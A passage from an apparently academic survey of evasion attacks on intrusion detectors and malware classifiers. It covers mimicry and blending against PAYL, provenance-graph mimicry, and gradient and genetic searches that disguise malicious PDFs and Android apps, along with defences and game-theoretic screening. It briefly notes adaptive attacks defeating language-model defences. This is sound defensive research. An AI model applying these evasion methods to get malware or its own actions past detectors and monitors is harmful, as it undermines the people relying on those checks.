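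Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works and roughly what its record contains, which they thought realistic because the same software behaves similarly on similar machines. They also assumed that the attacker can take over the program without making any unusual calls, which is true of many common attacks but not all.

### PAYL and the bytes in a packet

Other detectors look at network traffic. *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection* (Wang and Stolfo, 2004) introduced PAYL, which counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in a packet's payload, the data it carries apart from the addressing information. Ordinary web requests consist mostly of printable characters, whereas the machine code in an attack uses many other bytes. Long packets are more likely than short ones to carry images or programs, so PAYL keeps a separate profile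 for each packet length and each network service.

A profile contains the average frequency $\bar y_i$ of each byte value and its standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The usual way to compare a new packet's frequencies $x$ with such a profile is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d^2(x, \bar y) = (x - \bar y)^T C^{-1} (x - \bar y),$$

where $C$ holds the variances and covariances of the frequencies. It counts a deviation for less if the frequency normally varies a lot. Wang and Stolfo simplified it so that PAYL could keep up with a fast network. They treated the byte values as independent, which removes the covariances, and replaced the squares with absolute differences:

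$$d(x, \bar y) = \sum_i \frac{|x_i - \bar y_i|}{\sigma_i + \alpha}.$$

The small constant $\alpha$ prevents division by zero when a byte value never occurs in training. It also makes the detector more tolerant, which is useful when there is little training data.

Suppose there are only three byte values, A, B and C, and $\alpha$ is 0.01:

| | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average frequency | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
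| Standard deviation plus $\alpha$ | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| Ordinary packet | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.5 + 1 + 0 = 1.5 |
| Attack packet | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3 + 2 + 8 = 13 |

Wang and Stolfo suggest 256 as a starting point for the threshold, since it allows each of the 256 byte values to be about one standard deviation from its average. The equivalent threshold here is 3. PAYL raises an alarm only if the score exceeds the threshold, so it accepts the ordinary packet and flags the attack.

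On a public collection of simulated attacks from 1999, PAYL detected 57 of the 97 attacks it could in principle have detected, with a false-positive rate below 1 percent for each service. Wang and Stolfo also trained it on real traffic to a Columbia University web server from August 2003. It then flagged 1.3 percent of the September packets, compared with 0.0084 percent of the August packets. It caught the Code Red II worm, but it also flagged many PDF files, which people had started uploading because it was student application season.

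Wang and Stolfo described PAYL as resistant to mimicry. They argued that an attacker wouldn't know what normal traffic to the target looked like. The attacker would have to observe it for a long time, then work out how to pad the attack to match.

### Blending into normal traffic

Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006), in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, put this to the test. Polymorphic attacks already changed their appearance each time to avoid signatures, but they still didn't look like normal traffic. A blending attack also has to match the profile. Its objective is to find a payload $p'$ such that

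$$d(p', \bar y) \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad p' \text{ still carries out the attack.}$$

The attacker can encode most of the harmful code in bytes that are common in normal traffic and pad the packet with harmless bytes. However, the part that exploits the vulnerability and the part that decodes the rest must work without being decoded. These parts and the information needed for decoding take up space and push the byte frequencies away from normal.

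Filler can correct the frequencies, but it makes the payload longer. If the encoded attack has $n$ bytes and uses byte value $i$ with frequency $\hat f_i$, while normal traffic uses it with frequency $f_i$, then the shortest payload that matches the profile perfectly has length

$$n' = n \cdot \max_i \frac{\hat f_i}{f_i}.$$

In the example above, byte C makes up 60 percent of the attack and 20 percent of normal traffic, so a perfect match requires three times the original length. An attack of 10 bytes (2 of A, 2 of B and 6 of C) would grow to 30 bytes. But the attacker only has to reduce the score to the threshold of 3. With 20 bytes (8 of A, 6 of B and 6 of C), the score is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, which PAYL accepts. The tolerance that prevents false alarms on ordinary packets therefore reduces the filler needed from 20 bytes to 10.

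Fogla and colleagues collected about 15 days of web traffic to their department at Georgia Tech in November 2004. They trained PAYL on the 4.4 million packets from the first 14 days and let the attacker learn from the last day's traffic. The attack exploited a real vulnerability in Windows Media Services and carried 558 bytes of harmful code. The researchers tested it at three common packet lengths (418, 730 and 1,460 bytes) against two versions of PAYL, one that counts single bytes and one that counts pairs of neighbouring bytes.

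The attacker didn't need to observe traffic for long. The attacker's estimate of the profile stabilized after 8 to 14 packets of the relevant length for single bytes, and after 18 to 40 for byte pairs. The estimate was rough but close enough, because PAYL tolerates some deviation.

Before the blending attack, Fogla and colleagues tried CLET, a public tool that adds filler to an attack but doesn't re-encode the harmful code to match the profile. For each version of PAYL and each packet length, there was a threshold at which PAYL caught every CLET attack. The blended attacks scored far below those thresholds. Fogla (2007) concludes in *Improving the Efficiency and Robustness of Intrusion Detection Systems* that detection and false-positive rates on a test set are not enough to evaluate a detector.

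Fogla and colleagues then lowered PAYL's thresholds until it flagged a given share of normal packets. The attacker could respond by splitting the attack over more packets, which leaves more room for filler in each one. They tried two ways of encoding the attack, and the table shows the smaller number of packets needed to get through.

| False-positive rate | 418 bytes: single / pairs | 730 bytes: single / pairs | 1,460 bytes: single / pairs |
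|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 / 12 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 2 |
| 1% | 12 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| 0.1% | 5 / 6 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 |

Longer packets make the attack easier because the parts that can't be made to look normal take up a smaller share of each packet. Lowering the detection threshold makes the attack harder, but the false alarms quickly make this impractical. The department received around 311,000 packets a day, so a false-positive rate of 1 percent would mean about 3,100 false alarms a day. The attack evaded detection even at a false-positive rate of 10 percent.

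The extra length also hindered this attacker very little, because the exploit had to send about 10 kilobytes to work, and the largest entry in the table, 17 packets of 418 bytes, totals only about 7 kilobytes. An attack that had to fit into one short packet would have been much harder to disguise. Fogla and colleagues tested only one exploit on traffic to one department, and they assumed that the attacker already controlled a computer that communicated with the target.

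Counting byte pairs should make blending harder, since the attacker has to match the order of neighbouring bytes as well as their frequencies. Attacks scored higher on pairs, but so did normal packets, which forced the thresholds up. In the table, attackers needed more packets against pairs than against single bytes in three of the twelve comparisons and fewer in four. Fogla and Lee (2006) repeated the experiment with better search methods in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems* and found a modest advantage for pairs. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the smallest successful attack was 1,460 bytes against the single-byte detector and 2,190 bytes against the pair detector.

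### Why a hard problem gave little protection

Fogla and Lee also studied how difficult blending is in general. They showed that finite-state machines, some with a probability for each step, can represent PAYL and several similar detectors. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether an attacker can encode a given attack so that such a machine accepts it. The problem remains hard if the machine tolerates a fixed proportion of errors.

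The proof constructs a detector that has one part for each clause of a logical formula. The detector accepts the encoded attack only if the attacker's choices correspond to true and false values that satisfy every clause. A fast method for evading every detector of this kind would therefore also solve every such formula quickly, and nobody knows a method that does.

Wagner and Soto also used finite-state machines, but their search was easier because their attacker could choose each filler call separately. A blending attacker replaces each byte value the same way throughout the payload, so a replacement that helps in one place can create an unfamiliar byte pair in another. The replacement also has to appear in the decoding information.

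In practice, Fogla and Lee could still find good blending attacks quickly. For single bytes, they turned the problem into an integer program, the same type of problem as in the spam filter game of Dalvi and colleagues, and gave it to a commercial solver. The solver took 6.5 seconds on average on a 2 GHz processor, and its answers were within 0.2 percent of the best possible. For pairs, they started with a random encoding and improved it in small steps. This took about 10 minutes for 25,000 rounds and usually produced a better match than the original method of Fogla and colleagues.

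An NP-completeness proof shows that some cases are hard, and the hard cases in this proof are detectors built to represent difficult formulas. PAYL's profile instead describes web traffic, in which a limited set of characters accounts for most of the bytes. For single bytes, simply matching the attack's most common bytes to the most common bytes in normal traffic gave nearly the same scores as the solver. The attacker also needs only an encoding that scores below the threshold, not the best one, and can compute it privately before sending anything.

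Restricting the attacker's encoding helped the defender more than the difficulty of the search did. When Fogla and Lee limited the attacker to a more rigid scheme, which can't replace each byte value freely, the scores against single-byte PAYL at least doubled for packets of 418 and 730 bytes. The attack still got through, but it needed more packets.

### What the profile leaves out

A profile can constrain an attack only through the statistics it measures. If a harmful object $x'$ and a harmless object $x$ have the same features, $\phi(x') = \phi(x)$, then every function of those features gives them the same score, and no threshold separates them. For example, rearranging the bytes of a packet does not change its single-byte PAYL score, even if one order crashes the server and another is meaningless. Similarly, pH does not distinguish opening a program library to read it from opening the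 password file to change it.

To counter these attacks, Fogla and colleagues suggest modelling the structure and meaning of the traffic, or combining several models with independent features so that the attacker has to satisfy most or all of them. They also suggest choosing at random which bytes to pair, so that the attacker doesn't know exactly what to match. But richer models take longer to run, and PAYL used simple statistics because it had to keep up with a fast network. Models with many features can also fit their training data too closely and make more mistakes on new traffic.

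More recent detectors measure much more of what happens on a computer by building a provenance graph, which records how processes, files and network connections affect each other. If a browser downloads a file and then runs it, the graph connects the browser, the file and the new process. This lets a detector relate an event to others that happened long before it, which isn't possible with a window of six calls.

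The full graph is too large to compare directly with past graphs, so each detector summarises it. StreamSpot, for instance, cuts the graph into small fragments, converts them into a list of numbers and measures the cosine similarity between that list and the lists for normal graphs. It also replaces the names of files and processes with their general types, so it records a password file only as a file.

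In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023) tested whether mimicry still works against intrusion detectors. Their attacker leaves the attack unchanged but adds activity copied from legitimate processes. In one example, taken from a US defence research exercise, a malicious advertising server takes over Firefox and starts a new process with full privileges. The disguised version would also start processes that behave like the ones Firefox normally starts.

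Adding normal activity can hide an attack from a detector that summarises the whole graph. Suppose a detector counts two kinds of fragment, one that occurs in normal activity and one that occurs only in the attack. Normal graphs then point in the direction (1, 0). A graph with 2 normal fragments and 6 attack fragments has a cosine of 0.32 with that direction, so the detector flags it. If the attacker adds 58 normal fragments, the graph becomes (60, 6) and the cosine rises to 0.995, although all six attack fragments are still there. StreamSpot's summary keeps even less information, because it adds up the fragments' contributions and records only the sign of each total.

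Goyal and colleagues tested five detectors on more than 100 attack graphs from public datasets and evaded every detector on every graph. One of them, ProvDetector, examines only the rarest paths through a graph, so it should be harder to fool by adding common activity. Goyal and colleagues also used mimicry to evade several detectors at once and adapted it to live attack demonstrations.

They also tried RL-S2V, a general-purpose method that learns to alter graphs to fool a classifier. After seven days, it hadn't once evaded StreamSpot, one of the simpler detectors. A developer who had tested StreamSpot only against RL-S2V could easily have concluded that it was robust.

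Goyal and colleagues place no limit on how much extra activity attackers can generate in the processes they control, whereas a packet has a maximum length. A detector that also limited the amount of activity might force attackers to accept a worse match to normal activity, as short packets did with PAYL.

Since then, researchers have tried to make detectors more accurate and more resistant to this kind of attack. *ORTHRUS* (2025) notes that industry remains reluctant to adopt provenance detectors, despite reports of near-perfect accuracy for recent ones. *MirGuard* (2025) presents a detector intended to withstand deliberate manipulation of the graph. According to Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban, evasions that rely only on event frequency work less well against newer detectors that judge each node in the graph separately. These detectors also consider what the node represents, the order of events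 and the neighboring nodes, so an attacker has to make the attack's events fit their context as well as look common.

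## Malware classifiers and changes that must keep the program working

A static malware classifier scores a program or document from its contents, without running it. Defenders can also run a file in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what the file does, but this takes much longer. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) ran 16 virtual machines on a desktop computer and could test only about 1,000 files an hour.

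Researchers have studied evasion on several static classifiers, including these three:

| Classifier | Files | Features | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Android apps | Presence or absence of permissions, web addresses and other components | Linear support vector machine |
| PDFrate | PDF documents | 202 counts, sizes, positions and other properties | Random forest of 1,000 decision trees |
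| Hidost | PDF documents | Presence or absence of 6,087 paths through the document's internal structure | Support vector machine with a curved boundary |

A support vector machine (SVM) is trained to find the boundary that separates two classes with the widest margin. A linear SVM adds up feature weights, as the spam filters did. PDFrate's score is the share of its trees that output "malicious", and the threshold is usually 0.5. Hidost's developers reported an accuracy above 99.9 percent.

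Malware is harder to disguise than spam because a malicious program or document must still open and run after every change, while a spammer can add stray words to a message without breaking anything.

### From a list of numbers back to a working file

In a feature-space attack, an attacker who knows a classifier's features and weights works out which feature values it would classify as benign. The attacker then needs a real file with those values. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the space of real files the problem space.

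There is usually no formula for converting feature values back into a file. Many different files share the same features, and some combinations of features don't correspond to any file. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) notes that adding an object to a PDF makes the file larger, so an attacker who only adds an object can't also reduce the file size. PDFrate's features are especially interdependent. For example, a longer author name increases the file size, which shifts the relative positions of other items.

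Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attack on real files by four constraints:

- **Available transformations** are the changes that the attacker can make, for example only adding content, or also removing it.
- **Preserved semantics** is the behaviour that has to survive. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice the original and the modified file have to pass the same tests.
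- **Plausibility** means that the file looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the changes survive any clean-up before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Meeting these constraints can change features that the attacker never meant to touch. Let $z$ be the original file and $T$ the sequence of changes. The features of the new file are then

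$$\phi(T(z)) = \phi(z) + \delta + \eta,$$

where $\delta$ is the change that the attacker wanted and $\eta$ contains the side effects. The attacker looks for the $T$ that gives the lowest score while satisfying all four constraints.

Suppose an app scores 1.4 on a linear classifier that rejects anything above 0, and the attacker wants to add a feature with a weight of −1.5. The feature alone would lower the score to −0.1, and the classifier would accept the app. But code with that feature also needs a permission with a weight of 0.6 and refers to a web address with a weight of −0.2. The total change is only −1.1, so the app scores 0.3 and is still rejected. Side effects can also help the attacker, but the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

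Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real evasive file can exist only if a successful attack exists in feature space. The converse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted change in the features exactly, as with the pixels of an image. This is rarely possible with software, so the attacker has to search for a working program whose features evade the classifier.

Tests on feature vectors alone can make an attack look stronger than it is. PDFrate's developers had simulated an attacker who alters the most informative features to resemble those of harmless files. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov repeated this attack. It reduced accuracy considerably on feature vectors but had little effect when they built actual files, because they could change only five of the ten most informative features, and each change altered other features.

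### Lowering the score while staying near harmless files

Dalvi and colleagues' spammer wanted the cheapest change that would get a message past the filter. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, gave the attacker a fixed budget and looked for the lowest score within it:

$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}.$$

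Here $x^0$ is the original malicious sample, $g$ is the classifier's score and $d$ measures how much the attacker has changed the sample. A lower score is safer for the attacker, because a sample that barely passes would be caught if the defender lowered the threshold slightly.

The attacker uses the gradient of $g$ to take small steps in the direction that lowers the score fastest. These steps can lead into regions with no training examples, harmless or malicious. The training data does not determine the score there, so the search can get stuck at a point that the classifier still rejects. If the attacker trains a substitute classifier, it may also disagree with the real one in these regions.

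Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term:

$$\min_x \; g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right).$$

The $x_i$ are harmless examples, and $k$ is a function that is large when $x$ is close to $x_i$ and falls towards zero with distance, so the sum is large where harmless examples are dense. The parameter $h$ sets how quickly $k$ falls, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to density.

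Suppose the attacker has four harmless examples and is comparing two candidates. Candidate A has a score of −0.5 but is far from all four examples, so its density term is almost zero. Candidate B has a score of −0.3 and is at distances of 5, 10, 10 and 20 from them. With $k = e^{-d/h}$ and $h = 10$, B's average closeness is 0.37. If $\lambda = 1$, the total is −0.67 for B and −0.5 for A, so the attacker chooses B even though A has the lower score.

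The extra term makes the attack more reliable, but it usually requires more changes because the path no longer leads straight towards a lower score. Biggio and colleagues illustrated this by altering a handwritten 3 to make a classifier read it as a 7. Without the extra term, the result barely resembled a 7. Adding the term made it look like a mixture of the two digits, but the score fell more slowly.

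They also tested the attack on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDFs, using about 100 keyword counts as features. They allowed the attack only to increase these counts, because adding objects to a PDF is much easier than removing them without corrupting the file. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear SVM at a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. The second term made this attack less successful for the same number of changes, because the gradient already pointed in a good direction everywhere.

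The density term was essential against neural networks. Without it, the attack failed on most of the malicious samples, and the networks seemed much more robust than the SVMs. A network's score $g$ comes from a function whose slope is proportional to $g(1-g)$. At a score of 0.999, this factor is about 250 times smaller than at 0.5, so each step barely lowers the score and the search stops. The density term still gives the search a direction at such scores, and with it the attack succeeded far more often.

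Without the density term, attacks built using a substitute classifier trained on just 100 samples, labelled by querying the target, worked almost as well as attacks with full knowledge of the target. However, Biggio and colleagues changed only the keyword counts and did not build files with those counts.

Biggio and colleagues' analysis also suggests fitting the accepted region tightly around harmless files as a defence. The attacker then has to imitate those files, which may be impossible for a file that must contain a working exploit. The researchers expected this defence to produce more false positives, as such screens usually do.

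### PDF attacks with partial knowledge

Šrndić and Laskov tested real files on PDFrate's public website in 2014. They started with 100 malicious PDFs, and PDFrate gave 97 of them a score of 100 percent. PDFrate's developers had published descriptions of 135 of its 202 features. Šrndić and Laskov could change 68 of these, including 33 that they could only increase.

The attacker used two methods. The first copies as many features as possible from a harmless file. The attacker tried this with 30 harmless files and submitted the version that scored best on the attacker's own classifier. The second is the gradient-based search of Biggio and colleagues. A random forest has no gradient, so the attacker trained an SVM as a substitute.

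The table shows median scores for five of the six combinations they tested.

| What the attacker knows | Method | Median PDFrate score after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Copying | 42% |
| Features | Search with density term | 34% |
| Features and type of classifier | Copying | 37% |
| Features and training data | Search with density term | 29% |
| Features, training data and type of classifier | Copying | 28% |

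At a threshold of 50 percent, at least three quarters of the files would have got past PDFrate in every combination except copying with knowledge of the features alone. The files came from PDFrate's training data, which should have made them harder to disguise.

Knowing the features helped the attacker most, and everything else combined improved the best median score by only about 6 points. The training data also helped the attacker predict PDFrate's scores. An attacker who knew the type of classifier but had different training data built a copy that gave the disguised files a median score of 18 percent, while PDFrate gave them 37 percent. With the original data, the copy's median was 29 percent and PDFrate's was 28. Accurate predictions matter to an attacker who wants to avoid sending test files, which a defender may notice.

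### Searching by trial and error

Xu and colleagues needed neither a gradient nor a list of features. Their method makes random changes to a malicious PDF by deleting objects or by inserting and substituting objects from harmless files. It then gets a score for each variant and runs the variant in a sandbox to check that it still contacts the same internet addresses. For PDFrate, the search ranks variants by

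$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 0.5 - s(x) & \text{if the malicious behaviour survives} \\ \text{lowest possible value} & \text{if not,} \end{cases}$$

where $s(x)$ is PDFrate's score. The best variants go into the next round, and the search stops when one gets through. Xu and colleagues used 48 variants per round and at most 20 rounds in each run. They also kept sequences of changes that had worked and tried them on later files.

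They started from an archive of 10,980 malicious PDFs and selected 500 that ran properly in their sandbox, survived being taken apart and reassembled, and were detected by both Hidost and a copy of PDFrate that Šrndić and Laskov had made. These were the results:

| | PDFrate copy | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Original files with at least one evasive variant | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Evasive variants found | 16,985 | 2,859 |
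| Average time per original file | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Original files whose variants also evaded the other classifier | 2 | 388 |

Of the 1,384 candidate malicious files that still worked after reassembly, Hidost detected only 502, while the PDFrate copy detected 1,378. Reassembly may have changed the structure that Hidost relies on. The 100 percent success rate therefore applies only to files that Hidost still detected after reassembly.

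Hidost's developers designed it to resist evasion. In their own test, the strongest attack they could think of only increased the number of missed files from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. They had wrongly assumed that attackers could add content but not remove it. That mistake doesn't fully explain why the automated search did better than their attack, since 761 of the 2,859 evasive variants only added features. The search found combinations that the developers had not tried.

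The classifiers had learned many differences between malicious and harmless training files that had nothing to do with the harm. In one example, adding ordinary pages reduced a file's PDFrate score from 0.998 to 0.43. The change in the number of fonts had the most influence, because most malicious files in the training data contained no text and so no fonts, while almost every harmless document has at least one.

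Xu and colleagues counted a variant as successful only if it showed the same network behaviour as the original, so by their measure the attack lost none of its strength. In the font example, the file grew from about 36 to 504 kilobytes, but this would matter little to most attackers. The system-call detector pH had at least forced its attacker to settle for a different goal, whereas the PDF classifiers measured things that the attacker could change without losing anything important.

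Xu and colleagues thought that hiding the detector's scores might make their search impractical. A year later, *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) described a search that works without scores and reported a 100 percent evasion rate against PDFrate and Hidost, starting from the same 500 files. The search counts how many random changes it takes to alter the detector's decision and how many it takes to break the malware. These counts let the attacker measure progress even when the detector only accepts or rejects files.

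Such searches need repeated tests. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) notes that genetic search may not suit an attacker with limited time, computing power or queries. The attack on the PDFrate copy needed fewer than 300 sandbox runs per file on average, judging by its total running time and the sandbox's speed, which is practical for an attacker with a private copy of the classifier. The experiments used research classifiers and malware that exploited two Adobe reader flaws from 2007 and 2009, so the success rates don't apply to the security products of 2026.

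### Spreading the weights

A linear classifier that relies heavily on a few features is easy to evade, as Lowd and Meek found with spam. One defense is to limit the size of each weight. If every feature is either present or absent and no weight is larger than $k$, one change can lower the score by at most $k$, so an attacker who has to lower it by $G$ must change at least $G/k$ features. To lower the score by 2, changing two features with weights of 1 is enough, but with a limit of 0.25 the attacker must change at least eight.

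Sec-SVM applies this idea to DREBIN. Pierazzi and colleagues trained DREBIN and Sec-SVM on Android apps from 2017 and 2018 and tested them on a set that included 5,952 malicious apps. The full collection contained about 170,000 apps. They set Sec-SVM's limit to 0.25, requiring that it reduce the AUC by no more than 2 percent.

Before any attack, ordinary DREBIN caught 5,330 of the malicious test apps, or 90 percent, while the defended version, Sec-SVM, caught only 4,108, or 69 percent. Part of the difference may come from the thresholds, which were set separately for each classifier. Sec-SVM's loss of AUC was limited to 2 percent, which suggests that the two classifiers ranked apps about equally well overall.

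Pierazzi and colleagues then attacked both classifiers by transplanting code from harmless apps into malicious ones. The added code never runs, so the malware behaves as before, and the attack makes it hard for automatic analysis to recognise that the code is never run. The attacker knows the classifier completely and chooses pieces of code by their total effect on the score, including side effects. The attacker also avoids permissions that Android lists as dangerous, to keep the result plausible.

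The transplant tool enabled every malicious app it could process without an error to evade both ordinary DREBIN and Sec-SVM. The transplant usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. Pierazzi and colleagues ran the modified apps on an emulator to check that they still worked, but couldn't test every path through the code.

Evading Sec-SVM required more feature changes, as its designers intended, but this made little practical difference to the attacker because one piece of transplanted code can change many features at once. General statistics of the finished apps were also similar for both target classifiers. The number of changed features was a poor measure of the attacker's effort and had made Sec-SVM look more robust than it was.

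### Giving no credit for added content

Since so many attacks add harmless material, another defence is to make such material worthless to the attacker. A monotonic classifier never lowers its score when a feature increases:

$$x_i \le x'_i \text{ for every } i \quad \Rightarrow \quad s(x) \le s(x').$$

For a linear classifier, this means that no weight can be negative. If the harmful part of a program scores above the threshold by itself, an attacker then cannot get it through by adding content that only increases feature values. Good-word attacks and transplanted harmless code both fail under these conditions.

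The drawback of a monotonic classifier is that harmless features can't offset suspicious ones. Suppose the ability to send text messages adds 2.0 to an app's score, a library common in legitimate apps subtracts 1.5, and the threshold is 1.0. An ordinary classifier gives a messaging app with both features a score of 0.5 and accepts it. A monotonic classifier with the same positive weight can't subtract for the library, so it gives the app 2.0 and rejects it. Raising the threshold above 2.0 would let the app through, along with any malware whose only suspicious feature is the ability to send text messages.

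Pierazzi and colleagues cite a study of monotonic classifiers for Windows malware in which false positives were high and the detection rate fell by 13 percent on average. They also note that someone has to select suitable features by hand, which takes considerable work.

Some features can't provide the guarantee because their values fall when an attacker adds content. Adding pages to the PDF lowered its average file size per page from 36,028 to 7,408 bytes. A classifier that treats high values of this feature as suspicious would then give the PDF a lower score, even if the classifier is monotonic in the feature. Developers therefore have to use features that only go up when someone adds content.

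An attacker may also be able to remove or rewrite suspicious parts. Most of the variants that evaded Hidost involved some deletion, which monotonicity doesn't prevent. Pierazzi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, putting the smallest possible malicious part into a harmless app. A monotonic classifier would still score the result at least as high as the malicious part alone, so the attacker would need a part with very few suspicious features.

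### Features that the malware cannot do without

To resist deletion as well, a classifier needs features that the attacker can't remove without breaking the attack. Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it alone would compromise the malicious function. They studied four PDF classifiers. Hidost and its predecessor SL2013 use the document's structure, and two versions of PDFrate use its contents and metadata.

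A feature can be common in malware without being conserved. Much PDF malware relies on scripts, but Xu and colleagues' search reduced the number of JavaScript keywords in 10,728 of the 16,985 variants that evaded PDFrate. The keyword was optional, and the PDF reader ran the scripts without it. Tong and colleagues found that traditional statistical methods could not identify the conserved features, so they developed an algorithm to extract them.

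They used the features to train classifiers against simulated attacks. In each round, the simulation alters the feature vectors of malicious training examples until they evade the current classifier, and then the classifier learns from the altered examples. Tong and colleagues compared an attacker who could change any feature with one who had to obey

$$x'_j = x_j \quad \text{for every conserved feature } j.$$

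Without this condition, the training worked for the content-based classifiers but did not protect the structure-based ones well against Xu and colleagues' search, which produces real files. Adding the condition made the training effective for the structure-based classifiers too. The likely reason is that the unrestricted simulation removes features that real malware needs, so the classifier trains on malware that couldn't work and learns to rely less on the most dependable evidence.

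Conserved features can also occur in harmless files. If a classifier puts more weight on the presence of a script, for instance, it may reject more legitimate forms that use scripts. Conserved features may also depend on the exploit, since one attack may require a feature that is irrelevant to another.

Training directly on the variants from Xu and colleagues' search protected all four classifiers against that search, but classifiers trained this way were vulnerable to other attacks on real files. Similarly, Šrndić and Laskov had found that a local version of PDFrate trained on a different attack was less than 10 percent accurate on their own disguised files. The classifiers that Tong and colleagues trained with conserved features did well against a range of attacks, including some that changed the conserved features. The classifiers' robustness therefore didn't depend entirely on a correct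 list of what the malware needs.

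## Screens that retrain, anticipate the attacker or keep a secret

If a screen's rule is fixed, attackers can study it for as long as they like. Defenders can change the rule when attackers adapt, choose a rule that anticipates how attackers will adapt, or keep part of the rule secret.

### Retraining and its delay

A defender can't retrain on a new kind of attack until someone has found and labelled some examples of it. In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) call repeated retraining a weak solution because attackers tend to adapt quickly and each round requires many labelled examples.

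Suppose a mail provider retrains its filter every Monday on 5,000 newly labelled messages, and spammers need one day to find wording that gets past the new version. The filter then works against them on only one day in seven. Retraining every day would help, but the provider would have to label 35,000 messages a week.

Retraining also gives attackers a chance to corrupt the training data. If the provider relies on its users for labels, a spammer with enough accounts can mark spam as legitimate. An attacker can also mislead the screen without changing any labels. In a red herring attack, which Li and Vorobeychik describe from earlier research, early attacks contain a conspicuous feature they don't need. The screen learns to rely on this feature, and later attacks leave it out.

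In a boiling frog attack, the attacker gradually shifts what a screen accepts as normal. Suppose a detector accepts everything within a distance of 10 from the average, and recomputes the average each week from the objects it has accepted. Harmless objects stay centred on 0. If the attacker supplies a fifth of the accepted objects each week and places them all at 10, the average moves to 2 and the edge of the accepted region moves to 12. Placing the next week's objects at 12 moves the edge to 12.4. The edge approaches 12.5 in later weeks but never passes it, because the harmless objects keep pulling the average back.

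How far the attacker can shift the detector depends heavily on their share of the data. An attacker who supplies a twentieth of the accepted objects can't move the edge past about 10.5, but one who supplies more than half can eventually push the average so far that the detector rejects the harmless objects.

In *Anagram*, Wang, Parekh and Stolfo (2006) suggested watching how a server responds to the traffic that a detector is learning from. If a request causes an error, the detector can treat it as suspect. They acknowledged that an attacker could evade this check by putting the corrupting data into a web form that the server processes normally.

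The defender can avoid some of the delay by training on simulated attacks instead of waiting for real ones, as Tong and colleagues did with PDF classifiers. Li and Vorobeychik alternate simulation and training until the simulation produces no new evasive examples, because adding such examples only once gives little protection. They prove that if the process converges, it minimises an upper bound on the classifier's loss against the simulated attacker. In experiments on spam and handwritten digits, it did nearly as well as a much slower method that solves the problem exactly.

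The guarantee applies to the simulated attacker, but real attackers may have other options. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 language-model defences in 2025. Some of these were models trained on examples of attacks, and adaptive attacks got past those too.

### Choosing a threshold that allows for the response

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice, and the other sees it and responds. The defender of a screen usually moves first. If $s$ is the screen, $x$ is the attacker's object, $U_A$ is the attacker's payoff and $L$ is the defender's loss, the defender solves

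$$\min_s \; L(s, x^*(s)), \quad \text{where} \quad x^*(s) = \arg\max_x \; U_A(x, s).$$

The defender judges each screen by the loss it leads to after the attacker has responded.

Suppose the maker of a malicious app earns 4 units if the app shows users a moderate number of fraudulent ads and 10 if it shows them aggressively. The app store checks apps only after they have been on sale for a while, so a maker who is caught keeps this money but loses 8 units in future earnings. A high threshold catches only the aggressive version, and a low threshold catches both. The store's loss is the maker's payoff plus the cost of wrongly removing honest apps. That cost is 1 unit with the high threshold and 5 with the low one.

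| | Moderate app | Aggressive app |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold | Maker gets 4, store loses 5 | Maker gets 2, store loses 3 |
| Low threshold | Maker gets −4, store loses 1 | Maker gets 2, store loses 7 |

If the store uses the high threshold, the maker chooses the moderate app and the store loses 5. If it uses the low threshold, the store loses 7, because the maker would get caught with either app and does better with the aggressive one. The low threshold would reduce the loss from a moderate app to 1, but the maker wouldn't submit that app. The high threshold is therefore better, even though it never catches the app the maker submits.

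The store can reduce its loss further by choosing the threshold at random for each app. If it uses the low threshold with probability $q$, the moderate app earns $4 - 8q$ on average and the aggressive app always earns 2. When $q$ is below 1/4, the maker prefers the moderate app and the store's average loss is $5 - 4q$. Above 1/4, the maker switches to the aggressive app and the loss is $3 + 4q$. The loss is lowest at $q = 1/4$, where the store loses 4 instead of 5 and the maker earns 2 instead of 4. This works even if the maker knows $q$, as long as it doesn't know which threshold the store will use for a given app.

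Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, solved a general version of this game, with any number of features and possible attacks. They found that the defender usually has to randomise, because an attacker who could predict the rule would avoid it. The players move at the same time, but the defender's solution also gives the best guarantee against an attacker who knows the defender's probabilities.

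They also proved that the defender can ignore almost all possible classifiers. With 20 possible feature vectors, there are about a million ways to decide which ones to flag. The defender needs to consider only 21 of them, each of which flags every object whose potential reward to the attacker is above some threshold. If $r_i$ is the $i$-th lowest reward and $c_d$ is the cost of getting caught, then the probability of using threshold $r_i$, for thresholds above the lowest one in use, is

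$$\beta_i = \frac{r_i - r_{i-1}}{c_d}.$$

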